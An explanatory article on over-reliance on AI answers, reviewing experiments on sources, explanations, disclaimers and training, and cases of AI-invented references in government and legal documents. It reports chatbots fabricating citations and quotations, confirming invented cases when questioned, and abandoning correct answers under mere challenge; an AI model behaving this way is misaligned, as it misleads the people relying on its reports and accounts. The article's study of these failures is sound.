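| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9 | 76.9 | +3.0 |

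When Theta gave only an answer, people agreed with it more often if it was wrong than if it was right, because the questions had tempting wrong answers. Adding sources cut agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points and raised agreement with right ones by six. The six-point rise was not statistically significant by itself, but the difference between the effects on right and wrong answers was significant.

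Explanations made people agree more in both cases. When Theta already showed sources, adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2% to 76.9%, which undid most of the benefit of showing sources. People may have been satisfied with the explanation and not looked further.

This doesn't mean that AI companies should remove explanations. When half of Theta's answers were right, participants got 52.6% of the questions right with sources alone and 51.5% with sources and an explanation. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, they would do better with both once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time, because more of them would accept its right answers. With an AI that was right 90% of the time, they would get about 74% of the questions right with both and 69% with sources alone. Accepting every answer would get them 90%, so under-reliance would then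 be the larger problem.

Sources also made people more confident, whether or not Theta was right. When Theta was wrong, adding sources to the bare answer raised average confidence in the final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One from Theta included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it did not. Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, which occurred on only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the gap.

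### Displaying a source and opening it

Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, 45 clicked on at least one source for each of the four questions that came with links, and the rest did so for one, two or three of them. Overall, participants opened a source on 26% of the occasions when they could.

When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but did not click. When Theta was right, the figures were 81.7% and 74.8%. People spent an average of 2.1 minutes on questions where they clicked, about a minute longer than on the others.

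These comparisons don't measure the effect of clicking, because participants chose when to click. Careful people may click more and also do better even without clicking. People may also have clicked on the questions that puzzled them most, in which case the comparisons would understate the benefit. When Theta was wrong, 63% of those who clicked still ended up with the wrong answer, although the sources were good. Kim and colleagues recorded whether people opened a page, not whether they found the relevant passage.

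People seem to check sources more when someone is watching. In an earlier part of the same project, 16 participants used ChatGPT while explaining their thoughts aloud to a researcher, and they clicked on sources about 64% of the time. The tasks differed, so being watched may not explain the whole difference.

Clicking was even rarer in a small study by Ouyang and Narechania. They asked 12 undergraduates to use nine chatbots and judge the accuracy of the answers, but didn't mention references. Rates were highest for ChatGPT, where the students hovered over about 22% of the references and clicked on about 12%. Average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most systems, including some with poor references. Twelve students are too few to rank the chatbots, but the low rates are consistent with the larger experiment.

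The number of references is also a poor guide to how well they support an answer. Claude gave exactly ten references every time Ouyang and Narechania repeated a question, probably because its developers had fixed the number in the software.

If people don't open sources, irrelevant ones might reassure them as much as good ones. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 303 people, who each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw no citations, while others saw one or five. The experimenters found the "valid" citations by running a Google search on the answer ChatGPT had just written, so these were pages that resembled the answer, not sources it came from. Other participants saw random links from earlier participants' questions.

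Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not significant. According to the abstract, even random citations increased trust, but the detailed results give this less support. In the regression, citations added 0.39 points to trust, but random ones added 0.27 points less. Random citations therefore increased trust by about 0.13 points compared with no citations, and the regression does not test whether this increase differs from zero.

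Participants checked the citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (about 10%), even though checking only meant moving the mouse over a citation to see its web address. When people checked random citations, they trusted the answer no more than people who had seen no citations (7.55 against 7.73, not a significant difference). Yet they didn't trust the chatbot any less on later questions. Trust ratings also don't measure reliance, because someone may rate an answer 8 out of 10 and still look it up before acting on it.

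All three studies let participants decide whether to open a source. They show how little an optional link achieves, but not what would happen if an employer required people to open it. An employer could enforce that requirement by asking for the supporting passage, copied from the source, alongside each important claim. An AI tool can help find the passage, as long as the checker then reads it on the original page, because the tool may invent both the quotation and the reference.

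### References that nobody opened

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy in March 2026, and the government published it for comment on 10 April. Sixteen days later the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it. In his statement, reproduced in SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026), he confirmed that the reference list contained fictitious sources and called unverified AI-generated citations "the most plausible explanation". He did not say how many sources were fictitious. According to Moonstone, the newspaper News24 had identified at least six among 67 references, while iAfrica quotes Malatsi telling parliament that there were at most six.

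The false references were hard to spot by eye because, as TechCentral reports, they combined real journals with authors who had not written the articles. The press noticed them before the department did. Two officials later admitted using ChatGPT to edit the document, and the department suspended them pending an investigation. It was the second South African department in less than a week to suspend staff over invented references in a cabinet-approved document. ITWeb dates the formal withdrawal to 12 June. The department had planned to publish a new draft in January 2027, but by September Malatsi was promising one by March (Schutters, 2026, *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*).

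Malatsi complained that nobody had disclosed the use of AI. Reviewers would have known where to look if someone had, but the references would still have needed checking. Documents can contain false references even when nobody used AI, and people who break the rules on AI use are unlikely to disclose it. The department now wants checks that don't depend on disclosure, and a panel of seven outside experts will assess the evidence and references in the new draft.

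Dead links made researchers at the Westfälische Hochschule, a German university of applied sciences, suspicious of two reports that ENISA published in October and November 2025. heise's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports* cites Der Spiegel's count of 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in one of them. Websites often move pages, so a dead link alone doesn't show that an AI invented the source. But one link to a supposed Microsoft page contained the name APT29, although Microsoft calls that group of Russian hackers Midnight Blizzard. ENISA admitted that there were errors and that its staff had used AI for what it called "minor editorial revisions". Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers, said that one click would have been enough to find the problem.

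The *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025*, dated October, appears to be one of the two reports. The log at the end of the current version has the entry "References edited" for both December 2025 and January 2026. It doesn't show which references changed or why, so a reader who relied on the October version can't tell from the log whether a source they used has changed. A proper audit trail would include the old reference, the new one and the name of the person who made the change.

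In October 2025 the consulting firm Deloitte Australia agreed to refund part of its fee for a government report on welfare compliance that cited works that did not exist and contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The contract was worth about 440,000 Australian dollars. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, had noticed the false references. Deloitte disclosed in the corrected version that its staff had used an OpenAI model.

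In each of these cases, an outsider found the errors after publication, though the documents had passed at least some internal review. Reviewers may each have assumed that someone else had opened the sources. Making one named person responsible for the reference list would remove that excuse.

### How many references to check

Someone who receives a long document may not have time to look up every reference, but a random sample has a good chance of exposing a careless one. If *K* of its *N* references are false and the reader checks *n* at random, the chance that the sample contains no false reference is

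$$\frac{\binom{N-K}{n}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

The top line counts the possible samples that contain only genuine references, and the bottom line counts all possible samples. With 6 false references among 67, as in South Africa's draft, a sample of 20 misses all six about 11% of the time, so it finds at least one about 89% of the time. With 26 bad footnotes among 492, as in the ENISA report, a sample of 20 finds at least one about 67% of the time. The chance is lower mainly because a smaller share of ENISA's footnotes was bad, 5% against 9%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reader would need to check 26 references in the South African draft and 53 in the ENISA report.

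This assumes that the reader recognises every false reference they look up. If the reader recognises only 70% of them, the chance of catching at least one in a sample of 20 from the South African draft falls from 89% to 76%.

One false reference in the sample is a reason to check all the others, because it means that nobody applied the source requirement to that reference, and perhaps nobody applied it to the rest. A sample with no false references is weaker evidence. If a reader checks 20 of 67 references and finds them all good, they can be 95% confident that the full list contains at most seven false ones.

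Random sampling also ignores how important each reference is. Crosscheck points out that the false footnotes in the HHS notices supported the part of the policy that most needed evidence. The law reserves three-quarters of the programme's money for approaches that rigorous evaluation has proven effective, and HHS conceded in its notice that educational standards for body literacy were almost entirely lacking. When few people have studied a subject, an AI system has little genuine research to cite. It therefore makes sense to check every reference behind the claims a decision depends on, and to sample the rest.

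Checking for dead links doesn't require sampling, because a simple program can try all 492 addresses in minutes and list those that fail. It would wrongly flag some genuine pages that had moved and miss working links to pages on the wrong subject, so a person still has to read the important sources.

### Source rules in courts and newsrooms

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which long predates chatbots, requires lawyers in US federal courts to check their legal arguments. A lawyer who files a signed document certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that existing law supports its arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. A judge can punish a lawyer who breaks the rule. In June 2023 a New York judge ordered Schwartz, a colleague and their firm to pay $5,000 over a filing that cited invented cases. The lawyers had made matters worse by standing by the cases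 after the court questioned the citations.

Some judges have since gone further. In July 2025, Judge Anna Manasco of the federal court in northern Alabama removed three lawyers from *Johnson v. Dunn*, reprimanded them publicly and referred them to the state bar. She reasoned that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers from citing invented cases. A month earlier, the High Court in London had warned that lawyers who did so could face contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, a police investigation.

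Newsrooms rely on their own rules. Guidance that the Associated Press issued in 2023 tells its journalists to treat the output of generative AI as unvetted source material and confirm it before publishing. An editor can enforce such a rule by refusing to run a story, and an employer can dismiss a journalist who ignores it. But no outside body has to approve the story first, and the rules only work if someone applies them. In May 2025 the *Chicago Sun-Times* distributed a supplement containing a summer reading list in which most of the books did not exist. A freelance writer had used AI to compile the list for King Features, which supplied the supplement. Neither the newspaper nor King Features caught the errors before publication, and King Features then stopped working with the writer.

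Invented sources are easier to catch in court than in a newspaper. The opposing lawyer has a strong motive to look up every citation, and legal databases quickly show whether a case exists. A newspaper's readers have less reason to check, and they can't look up an interview. An invented quotation from a real person may come to light only if that person complains.

There is little evidence that either kind of rule has reduced errors. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material, had collected several hundred by late 2025, and the number was rising quickly. The count could rise even if sanctions made each lawyer more careful, because more lawyers were using AI and more judges and opponents were looking for invented cases. To measure a rule's effect, researchers would have to check the citations in random samples of filings from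 before and after it was introduced, including filings that nobody had challenged. A newspaper could do the same with its own articles.

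## Testing a fluent account before accepting it

A reader can confirm every fact in an AI-written account and still accept a false conclusion. Records may show that a manager cut staff training in April and that a project missed its target in May, without showing that the cut caused the failure. People often act on that causal claim. A single page is unlikely to settle it, so the reader has to test the reasoning as well as the facts.

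### Six steps, worked on an invented example

Suppose a health clinic's online booking system has missed its target. A manager at a second clinic, who is about to install the same system, gives a chatbot the project files and asks what went wrong. It replies:

> The clinic launched online booking on 3 March, hoping that patients would book 40% of appointments online by May. Patients were keen, and 2,100 opened accounts in the first month. But in April the manager cut receptionists' training from three sessions to one. Receptionists were unsure of the new system, so they steered patients back to the telephone. Although the front desk took a fifth fewer calls in May than in February, patients booked only 12% of appointments online. The project failed because the clinic skimped on training, and future launches should include all three sessions.

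Before reading the chatbot's answer, the second manager should write down her own, how sure she is, and what would change her mind. She might write "patients couldn't find a convenient time, 50% sure". After reading a smooth explanation, she would find it hard to know what she would have thought without it. If she has no view, she should write that down too, because she then has nothing of her own to compare with the chatbot's answer.

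Some indirect evidence supports starting this way. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip with a chatbot whose answers contained plausible, deliberately planted falsehoods. According to a summary in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the study had 77 participants, and those who relied less on the falsehoods tended to start by working out what the task required. Heavy over-reliers skipped that step, copied whole paragraphs, and accepted false statements even after hesitating over them. Careful people may be more likely both to read the task first and to rely less on falsehoods, so the study doesn't show that reading the task first protects anyone.

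Next, the manager splits the account into claims and marks each one "observed" if she has found a record of it, "inferred" if somebody reasoned to it from other claims, or "unsupported" if she can find neither a record nor an argument.

| Claim | Mark | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The clinic launched on 3 March with a 40% target | Observed | The project plan gives both |
| 2,100 patients opened accounts in the first month | Observed | The booking system counts them |
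| Patients were keen | Inferred | They may have needed an account to order prescriptions |
| The manager cut training in April | Observed | Her email to staff is in the files |
| Unsure receptionists steered patients to the telephone | Unsupported | No interview, complaint or call record mentions it |
| Calls in May were a fifth below February's | Observed | The telephone log shows it |
| Patients booked 12% of appointments online in May | Observed | The booking system shows it |
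| The project failed because of the training cut | Inferred | It follows only if receptionists steered patients away |

Five of the eight claims are on record, but none of those five describes how receptionists behaved, so the account looks better documented than it is.

The manager then looks for contradictions and omissions. If receptionists were sending patients back to the telephone, the number of calls should have stayed about the same, yet it fell by a fifth. Calls may just be lower in May, so the drop is a warning sign but doesn't refute the account. The experiment with Theta suggested that some readers do notice contradictions.

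Omissions are harder to spot because nothing in the text points to them. One way to find them is to list what a full explanation would need and then look for each item. Here that includes the share of bookings made online in every month since the launch, but this explanation gives only May's. If the share was also about 12% in March, a cut made in April can't have caused the problem. The explanation also leaves out what happened when the 2,100 account holders tried to book.

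The fifth step is to write a rival account that fits the same observed claims. Perhaps the clinic released too few appointments for online booking, so patients opened accounts, found nothing free and gave up. This explains the many accounts and the few bookings without mentioning training. A chatbot can draft the rival, but fluency isn't evidence for either account.

Finally, the manager checks the claim on which the conclusion depends. She can find it by striking out claims one at a time. The conclusion still stands without the number of accounts, but without the claim about receptionists, the only link between the training cut and the low bookings is that both happened in the same spring. She should ask the receptionists about that claim and ask the first clinic how many appointments it released online, because the two accounts lead her to expect different answers.

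If the clinic released only 15% of its appointments online, patients booked four-fifths of them, and the clinic could not have met the 40% target however well its receptionists knew the system. If it released 60%, the rival explanation is wrong. The training explanation would still be possible but would need evidence, such as a difference between receptionists who attended three sessions and those who attended one.

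### Asking the model whether it is sure

Asking a chatbot "Are you sure?" is quick but does not provide independent evidence, because the reply comes from the same model. The chatbot may confirm something it made up, as ChatGPT did when the lawyer Steven Schwartz questioned it, or abandon a correct answer because its training favours agreement.

In *Certainty robustness* (2026), the effect of asking "Are you sure?" varied widely between models. One model corrected seven mistakes and changed two right answers to wrong ones, so its total of right answers rose from 169 to 174. Another corrected six mistakes but changed 72 right answers to wrong ones, and its total fell from 133 to 67. A user would need to know which sort of model they have before they could learn anything from a changed answer.

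*Not One Belief* (2026), a study of short factual answers, found that challenges with no content made models change right answers to wrong ones, while neither challenging a model nor asking it again corrected wrong answers. The earlier *TRUTH DECAY* (2025) found more encouraging results. Under repeated challenge, its models changed about 10% of their right answers, compared with up to 50% of their wrong ones by the fourth turn.

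Even with those favourable figures, the test is weak. If 80 of 100 answers are right, the model will change eight right answers and ten wrong ones. A changed answer is then slightly more likely to have been wrong than right, and its replacement may also be wrong. After four rounds of questioning, the chance that an unchanged answer is right rises only from 80% to 88%.

Arguing with a model can also make it give up a correct answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) took questions that seven leading models had answered correctly and challenged each model with a short argument for a wrong option, written by the same model or another one. The models abandoned their correct answers in 17.5% to 97.3% of cases, depending on the model. So if the clinic manager puts her rival account to the chatbot and it agrees with her, she has learned very little.

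Asking the same question many times in fresh conversations avoids this pressure, but a model can repeat a mistake consistently. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers, with 50 to each question. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on about three-quarters of the graduate-level science questions. Its most common answer was right on 52% of those questions, compared with 48% of all the graduate-level science questions, so consistency barely helped to identify the right answers. Consistency was a better guide for a smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini. GPT-4.1 dates from 2025 and the questions were very hard, so these error rates don't carry over to everyday use of newer models.

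### When a second model helps

The value of a second checker depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(\text{first misses}) \times P(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first misses})$$

If two checkers each miss 20% of errors and their misses are independent, 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of errors get past both. If they miss exactly the same errors, 20% get past both, and the second checker adds nothing. If the second misses 60% of the errors that got past the first, 12% get past both. This applies to people as well as to software.

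Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on some 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Picking at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a separate set of 349 models, the figure was 42%, against 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more on their errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. More accurate models may therefore be worse at catching each other's remaining mistakes.

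Asking more models doesn't necessarily solve this. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of that gap may be because weak models' votes counted as much as strong models' votes. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the votes alone weren't enough to identify which one.

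Comparing answers from a second model can still help a reader decide what to check. Suppose two models are each right on 80 of 100 questions. On 12 questions both are wrong, and on seven of those they give the same wrong answer, roughly the 60% rate that Kim and Garg's team found. The two models agree on 79 questions, and their shared answer is right on 72 of them (91%), so agreement is modest reassurance. On the 21 questions where they disagree, the first model is right only eight times (38%), so disagreement is a good reason to open a source.

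The second model should come from a different company and answer the question without seeing the first model's answer, which could sway it. Having it answer afresh is also better than having it grade the first answer. When Kim and Garg's team used one model to grade another's answers, the grader scored weaker models too highly because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own.

Giving the second model the original documents and a narrow question helps even more. The clinic manager could upload the booking records, ask what share of appointments the clinic released online, and then check the part of the records the model cites. Asking whether the account is convincing would only get her another opinion about style and plausibility.

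### Designs that make people think first

Writing down an answer before seeing the AI's is an example of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people must think before they can accept the machine's answer. The idea comes from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt snap judgements. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Their forcing designs reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people often found the most effective ones frustrating.

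Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises a study of 373 people who judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly on people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. In another study it summarises, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw only part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw the whole solution.

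*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing questions on longer AI-written work. In July and August 2025, 214 people reviewed plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for five tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan, a second had to consider what would happen if a key step failed, and a third did both. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

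According to the abstract, the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance", but it did so only compared with the what-if question. Neither group differed significantly from the people who clicked "Proceed". When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the assumptions question appeared to do harm. The odds of correctly judging whether the work contained an error were 55% lower than in the control group. Because the two analyses conflict, the experiment is a poor basis for adding either question to a workflow.

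Participants also found the what-if question more helpful, even though the group that saw it over-relied the most. An employer therefore can't judge these designs by asking staff which they prefer. But the questions appeared after people had seen and rated the draft, so the experiment provides little evidence about answering first.

### Disclaimers, highlighting and hidden answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which all 400 participants first answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the contents of jars in two photographs. They then saw advice from GPT-4o, which the experimenters had made good or bad at random, and answered again.

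A control group saw plain advice. The other three groups each saw one of these changes:

- The disclaimer added a sentence reminding people to verify the information and adapt it to their problem.
- Uncertainty highlighting coloured the words to which the model had given a low probability.
- The implicit answer removed the recommendation itself, so people had to work it out from the argument or finish the calculation.

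The table covers LSAT questions on which the advice differed from the participant's first answer. Advice is "unhelpful" if it would not have turned a wrong answer into a right one. The last column is the first percentage divided by the second, so a value of 1 would mean people followed helpful and unhelpful advice equally often.

| Version of the advice | Followed helpful advice (%) | Followed unhelpful advice (%) | Ratio |
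|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66 | 56 | 1.17 |
| Disclaimer | 71 | 44 | 1.62 |
| Uncertainty highlighting | 52 | 38 | 1.35 |
| Implicit answer | 58 | 37 | 1.54 |

All three changes lowered over-reliance, though the disclaimer's effect was of borderline statistical significance. Highlighting and the implicit answer also seem to have made people rely less on good advice, although those drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer raised the ratio significantly (p = 0.04, meaning chance alone would produce a difference this large about 4% of the time). Bo and colleagues tested the ratio 12 times across the two tasks and did not correct for this, so one such result may well be due to chance.

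No change improved the ratio on the jars. Hiding the final calculation there cut the share of people who moved towards unhelpful advice from 85% to 57%, but it also cut the share who moved towards helpful advice from 91% to 67%. Highlighting made people less willing to adopt good estimates in full.

Accuracy on the LSAT questions rose from 36.0% before the advice to 46.1% after it, with no significant difference between the groups. It would have reached 62.1% if people had always chosen the right answer when either they or the AI had it. Their confidence grew more after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

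The control group followed unhelpful advice on the LSAT questions 56% of the time, even though everyone in it had already committed to an answer. Readers who have their own answer can see that the advice disagrees with it, but they still have to test the claims to find out which is right.

A classroom experiment also offers tentative support for disclaimers. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave 199 computer science students a GPT-4 tutor in 2024. On a hard question that the tutor often handled badly, students' scores fell by an average of 0.10 out of 1 after they used it, while their confidence rose by almost a point on a seven-point scale. The paper concludes that warnings within the tutor's replies may have limited over-reliance. Neither experiment shows whether people would still heed a disclaimer after seeing it many times.

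### When the AI expresses doubt

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested warnings that appear on only some answers. They had 404 people answer eight yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. Most saw replies from a fictional search assistant, based on real replies from Microsoft's Copilot, and half of the replies were wrong. For one group, half of the replies began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". For another group, the phrase was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but".

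| What people saw | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| No AI | 74.2 |
| AI without expressions of doubt | 63.9 |
| AI with first-person doubt | 72.8 |
| AI with impersonal doubt | 67.9 |

Only first-person doubt produced a significant gain; the gain from impersonal doubt was smaller. The experimenters placed the phrases at random, so the phrases didn't indicate which replies were wrong. They probably worked by prompting people to check other sources. Participants in the first-person group reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of the replies that expressed doubt and 23% of the others.

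A model could do more good than this if it expressed doubt mainly when it was wrong, but it could do harm if it sounded sure of its errors. The models that produced these replies are three years old, so the experiment is better evidence of how readers react to wording than of how often current chatbots admit doubt.

### Accuracy ratings and traffic lights for physicians

A trial in Pakistan tested ratings that did carry information. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, randomly divided 72 physicians into two groups. According to the trial's registry entry, they had to have at least 10 hours of training in using ChatGPT or a similar model. (An earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, which the next section covers, asked whether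 wrong advice misleads physicians with AI training.)

Each physician worked through six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained a deliberate, clinically significant error. One group saw only the recommendations, while the other also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a rating for each case, shown as a percentage and a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families.

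Reviewers scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. According to the abstract, the group with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the benefit could be substantial or close to nothing. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the case ratings together, so it can't show which helped. The overall score also includes cases where the recommendations were sound, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from rejecting bad ones.

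The result may be better than a hospital would get. The researchers had planted the errors, so the three rating models were not especially likely to make the same ones. Other models may also make the mistakes that ChatGPT makes on its own, however, and so give them a green light. A hospital could test this by collecting real errors that its physicians had caught and counting how many got a green light. The study is also a preprint, so journal reviewers had not vetted it when it appeared in June 2026.

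### Whether the steps take too long

Checking an AI answer can take longer than doing the work oneself. In the experiment with medical questions, people who saw the plain AI replies averaged 2.13 minutes per question. Those without the AI averaged 1.57 minutes, mostly searching the internet, and got more answers right. When a quick search can settle a question, it makes sense to search instead of asking the chatbot.

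That AI was wrong half the time, which put it at a large disadvantage. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, they would get more answers right with it than without it if its accuracy exceeded about 75%, but they would still be slower with it.

In the 400-person experiment, the disclaimer hardly changed how long people spent on the advice relative to their first attempt. Hiding the answer nearly doubled that relative time on the jars but didn't improve the ratio, so extra time is not a sign that someone has checked well.

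*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. The six steps suit work where checking is also easier than solving. The manager might need a day of reading files and interviewing staff to explain the clinic's failure from scratch, but only half an hour to go through the steps. Someone with only five minutes can write down an answer, find the claim the conclusion depends on, and check that claim. These times are guesses, because the experiments timed single questions and not the whole procedure.

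The cost rule from earlier shows when it is worth spending half an hour on these steps. Suppose the half hour costs $25 of the manager's time and would expose a wrong explanation 60% of the time. If acting on a wrong explanation would waste $10,000 on a second failed launch, the steps are worth taking when the chance of error is above about 0.4%. If it would waste only $300 on extra training, the chance of error would have to be above about 14%.

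## Training people to be sceptical of AI answers

An employer who can't build a check into every task may instead train staff to be more sceptical. The training helps only if staff then reject more wrong answers without rejecting many more right ones. To do this, they must both tell right answers from wrong ones and act on the difference, as a definition quoted in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) makes clear.

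### Better discrimination or just more doubt

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, has a measure of discrimination called d′ ("d-prime"):

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here *H* is the share of wrong answers that people reject and *F* is the share of right answers they reject. The function *z* turns a share into a position on a bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(20%) is about −0.84. Someone who rejects right and wrong answers at the same rate has a d′ of zero, whatever that rate is.

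Suppose that before a course people reject 50% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, which gives a d′ of 0 − (−0.842), or about 0.84. After the course they reject 70% of wrong answers and 40% of right ones. Their d′ falls slightly, to 0.524 − (−0.253), or about 0.78, even though they catch more errors. If 10 answers in 100 are wrong, they now catch seven errors instead of five, but reject 36 right answers instead of 18. Had they kept their old d′ and just become more suspicious, they would have rejected about 72% of wrong answers while rejecting the same 40% of right ones.

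More doubt can still be worthwhile when errors are expensive. If people look up every answer they reject, at $15 each, the 20 extra rejections cost $300 and catch two more errors. That is $150 per extra error caught, which is worth paying if an error costs $2,000. But a manager can get the same effect without a course by telling staff to check more answers.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the same theory to model people who take advice from an AI. In the model, people are more accurate when they can better tell right advice from wrong, while the effect of a tendency to accept or reject advice depends on whether the person or the AI is more often right. A neutral attitude works best when the two are about equally accurate. When the AI is more accurate, people do better by leaning towards accepting its advice. A course that only makes people more doubtful could therefore do the most harm to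 those who use the most accurate AI systems.

### Explaining how chatbots go wrong

The simplest form of training is a short text. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) tested one on 36 Estonian students in their last year of school. In October 2024, they randomly assigned some students to read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it wisely, which took 4.3 minutes on average. The others read only its general introduction. All the students then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, half of which were wrong, and decided whether to use each solution.

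| Text | Wrong answers rejected (%) | Right answers rejected (%) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction only (17 students) | 44.1 | 19.1 | 0.73 |
| Full text (19 students) | 51.3 | 36.8 | 0.37 |

The d′ values come from the group averages. The rise in rejected right answers was statistically significant (p = 0.025), but the rise in rejected wrong answers was not. If 10 of every 100 answers were wrong, readers of the full text would catch less than one extra error and reject about 16 more right answers.

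With so few students, the true effect could be much smaller, or the text might even help a little. Puppart and Aru excluded five students who read the full text in under 30 seconds. The remaining students were probably more careful readers than an ordinary class, which should have made the text look more effective. Students who spent longer on a solution were more likely to reject it, whether it was right or wrong. Telling people to slow down might therefore make them doubt right answers as well as wrong ones.

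Puppart and Aru cite an earlier experiment by Morrill and Noetel, in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They suggest that people may trust ChatGPT differently from the simulated AI systems used in earlier experiments.

A short lesson can make people more selective about what they ask AI. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults without a university education either an animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. The analysis covered 592 people. Both versions made people less willing to ask higher-risk questions but had no clear effect on lower-risk ones. These results reflect what people said they would do, and avoiding higher-risk questions doesn't mean they can spot wrong answers to the questions they still ask.

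### Physicians with 20 hours of training

People can still be misled by AI errors after longer training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

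According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify* (Akhtar et al., 2025), physicians earned points for plausible diagnoses, for the findings that supported or opposed each one, and for sensible next steps. Physicians given error-free AI recommendations averaged 84.9%, while those given some flawed ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the flawed cases accounted for the whole gap, physicians scored about 28 percentage points lower on those cases.

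The trial shows that trained physicians remain vulnerable, but it can't show how much the course helped because everyone in the trial had taken it. They might have done far worse without the training.

The 14-point difference may also overstate the harm from accepting bad advice. The comparison group had good advice on those three cases, so a physician who spotted and ignored every error would still have lacked that help, and might have scored lower for that reason alone. To separate the two effects, the trial would have needed a third group that received no recommendation on those cases.

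### Practising on a chatbot

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) had better results with a two-hour practical workshop for students aged 13 to 15 at a French school. The students learned how language models produce text and why fluent answers can be wrong. Then, in small groups, they were given a task and a draft prompt, predicted whether the prompt would produce a satisfactory answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

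Two days later, 76 students from the workshop and 40 who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot, usually running GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three of the prompts left out information the chatbot needed, making poor answers likely, and nobody told the students this.

The workshop students' judgements of whether an answer was correct depended more on whether the prompt was complete than the other students' judgements did. Clerc and colleagues interpret this as better judgement. After accepting an incomplete prompt, the workshop students asked follow-up questions 59.2% of the time, against 27.9% for the other students. Their final answers also scored slightly higher, at 11.4 out of 20 against 10.3.

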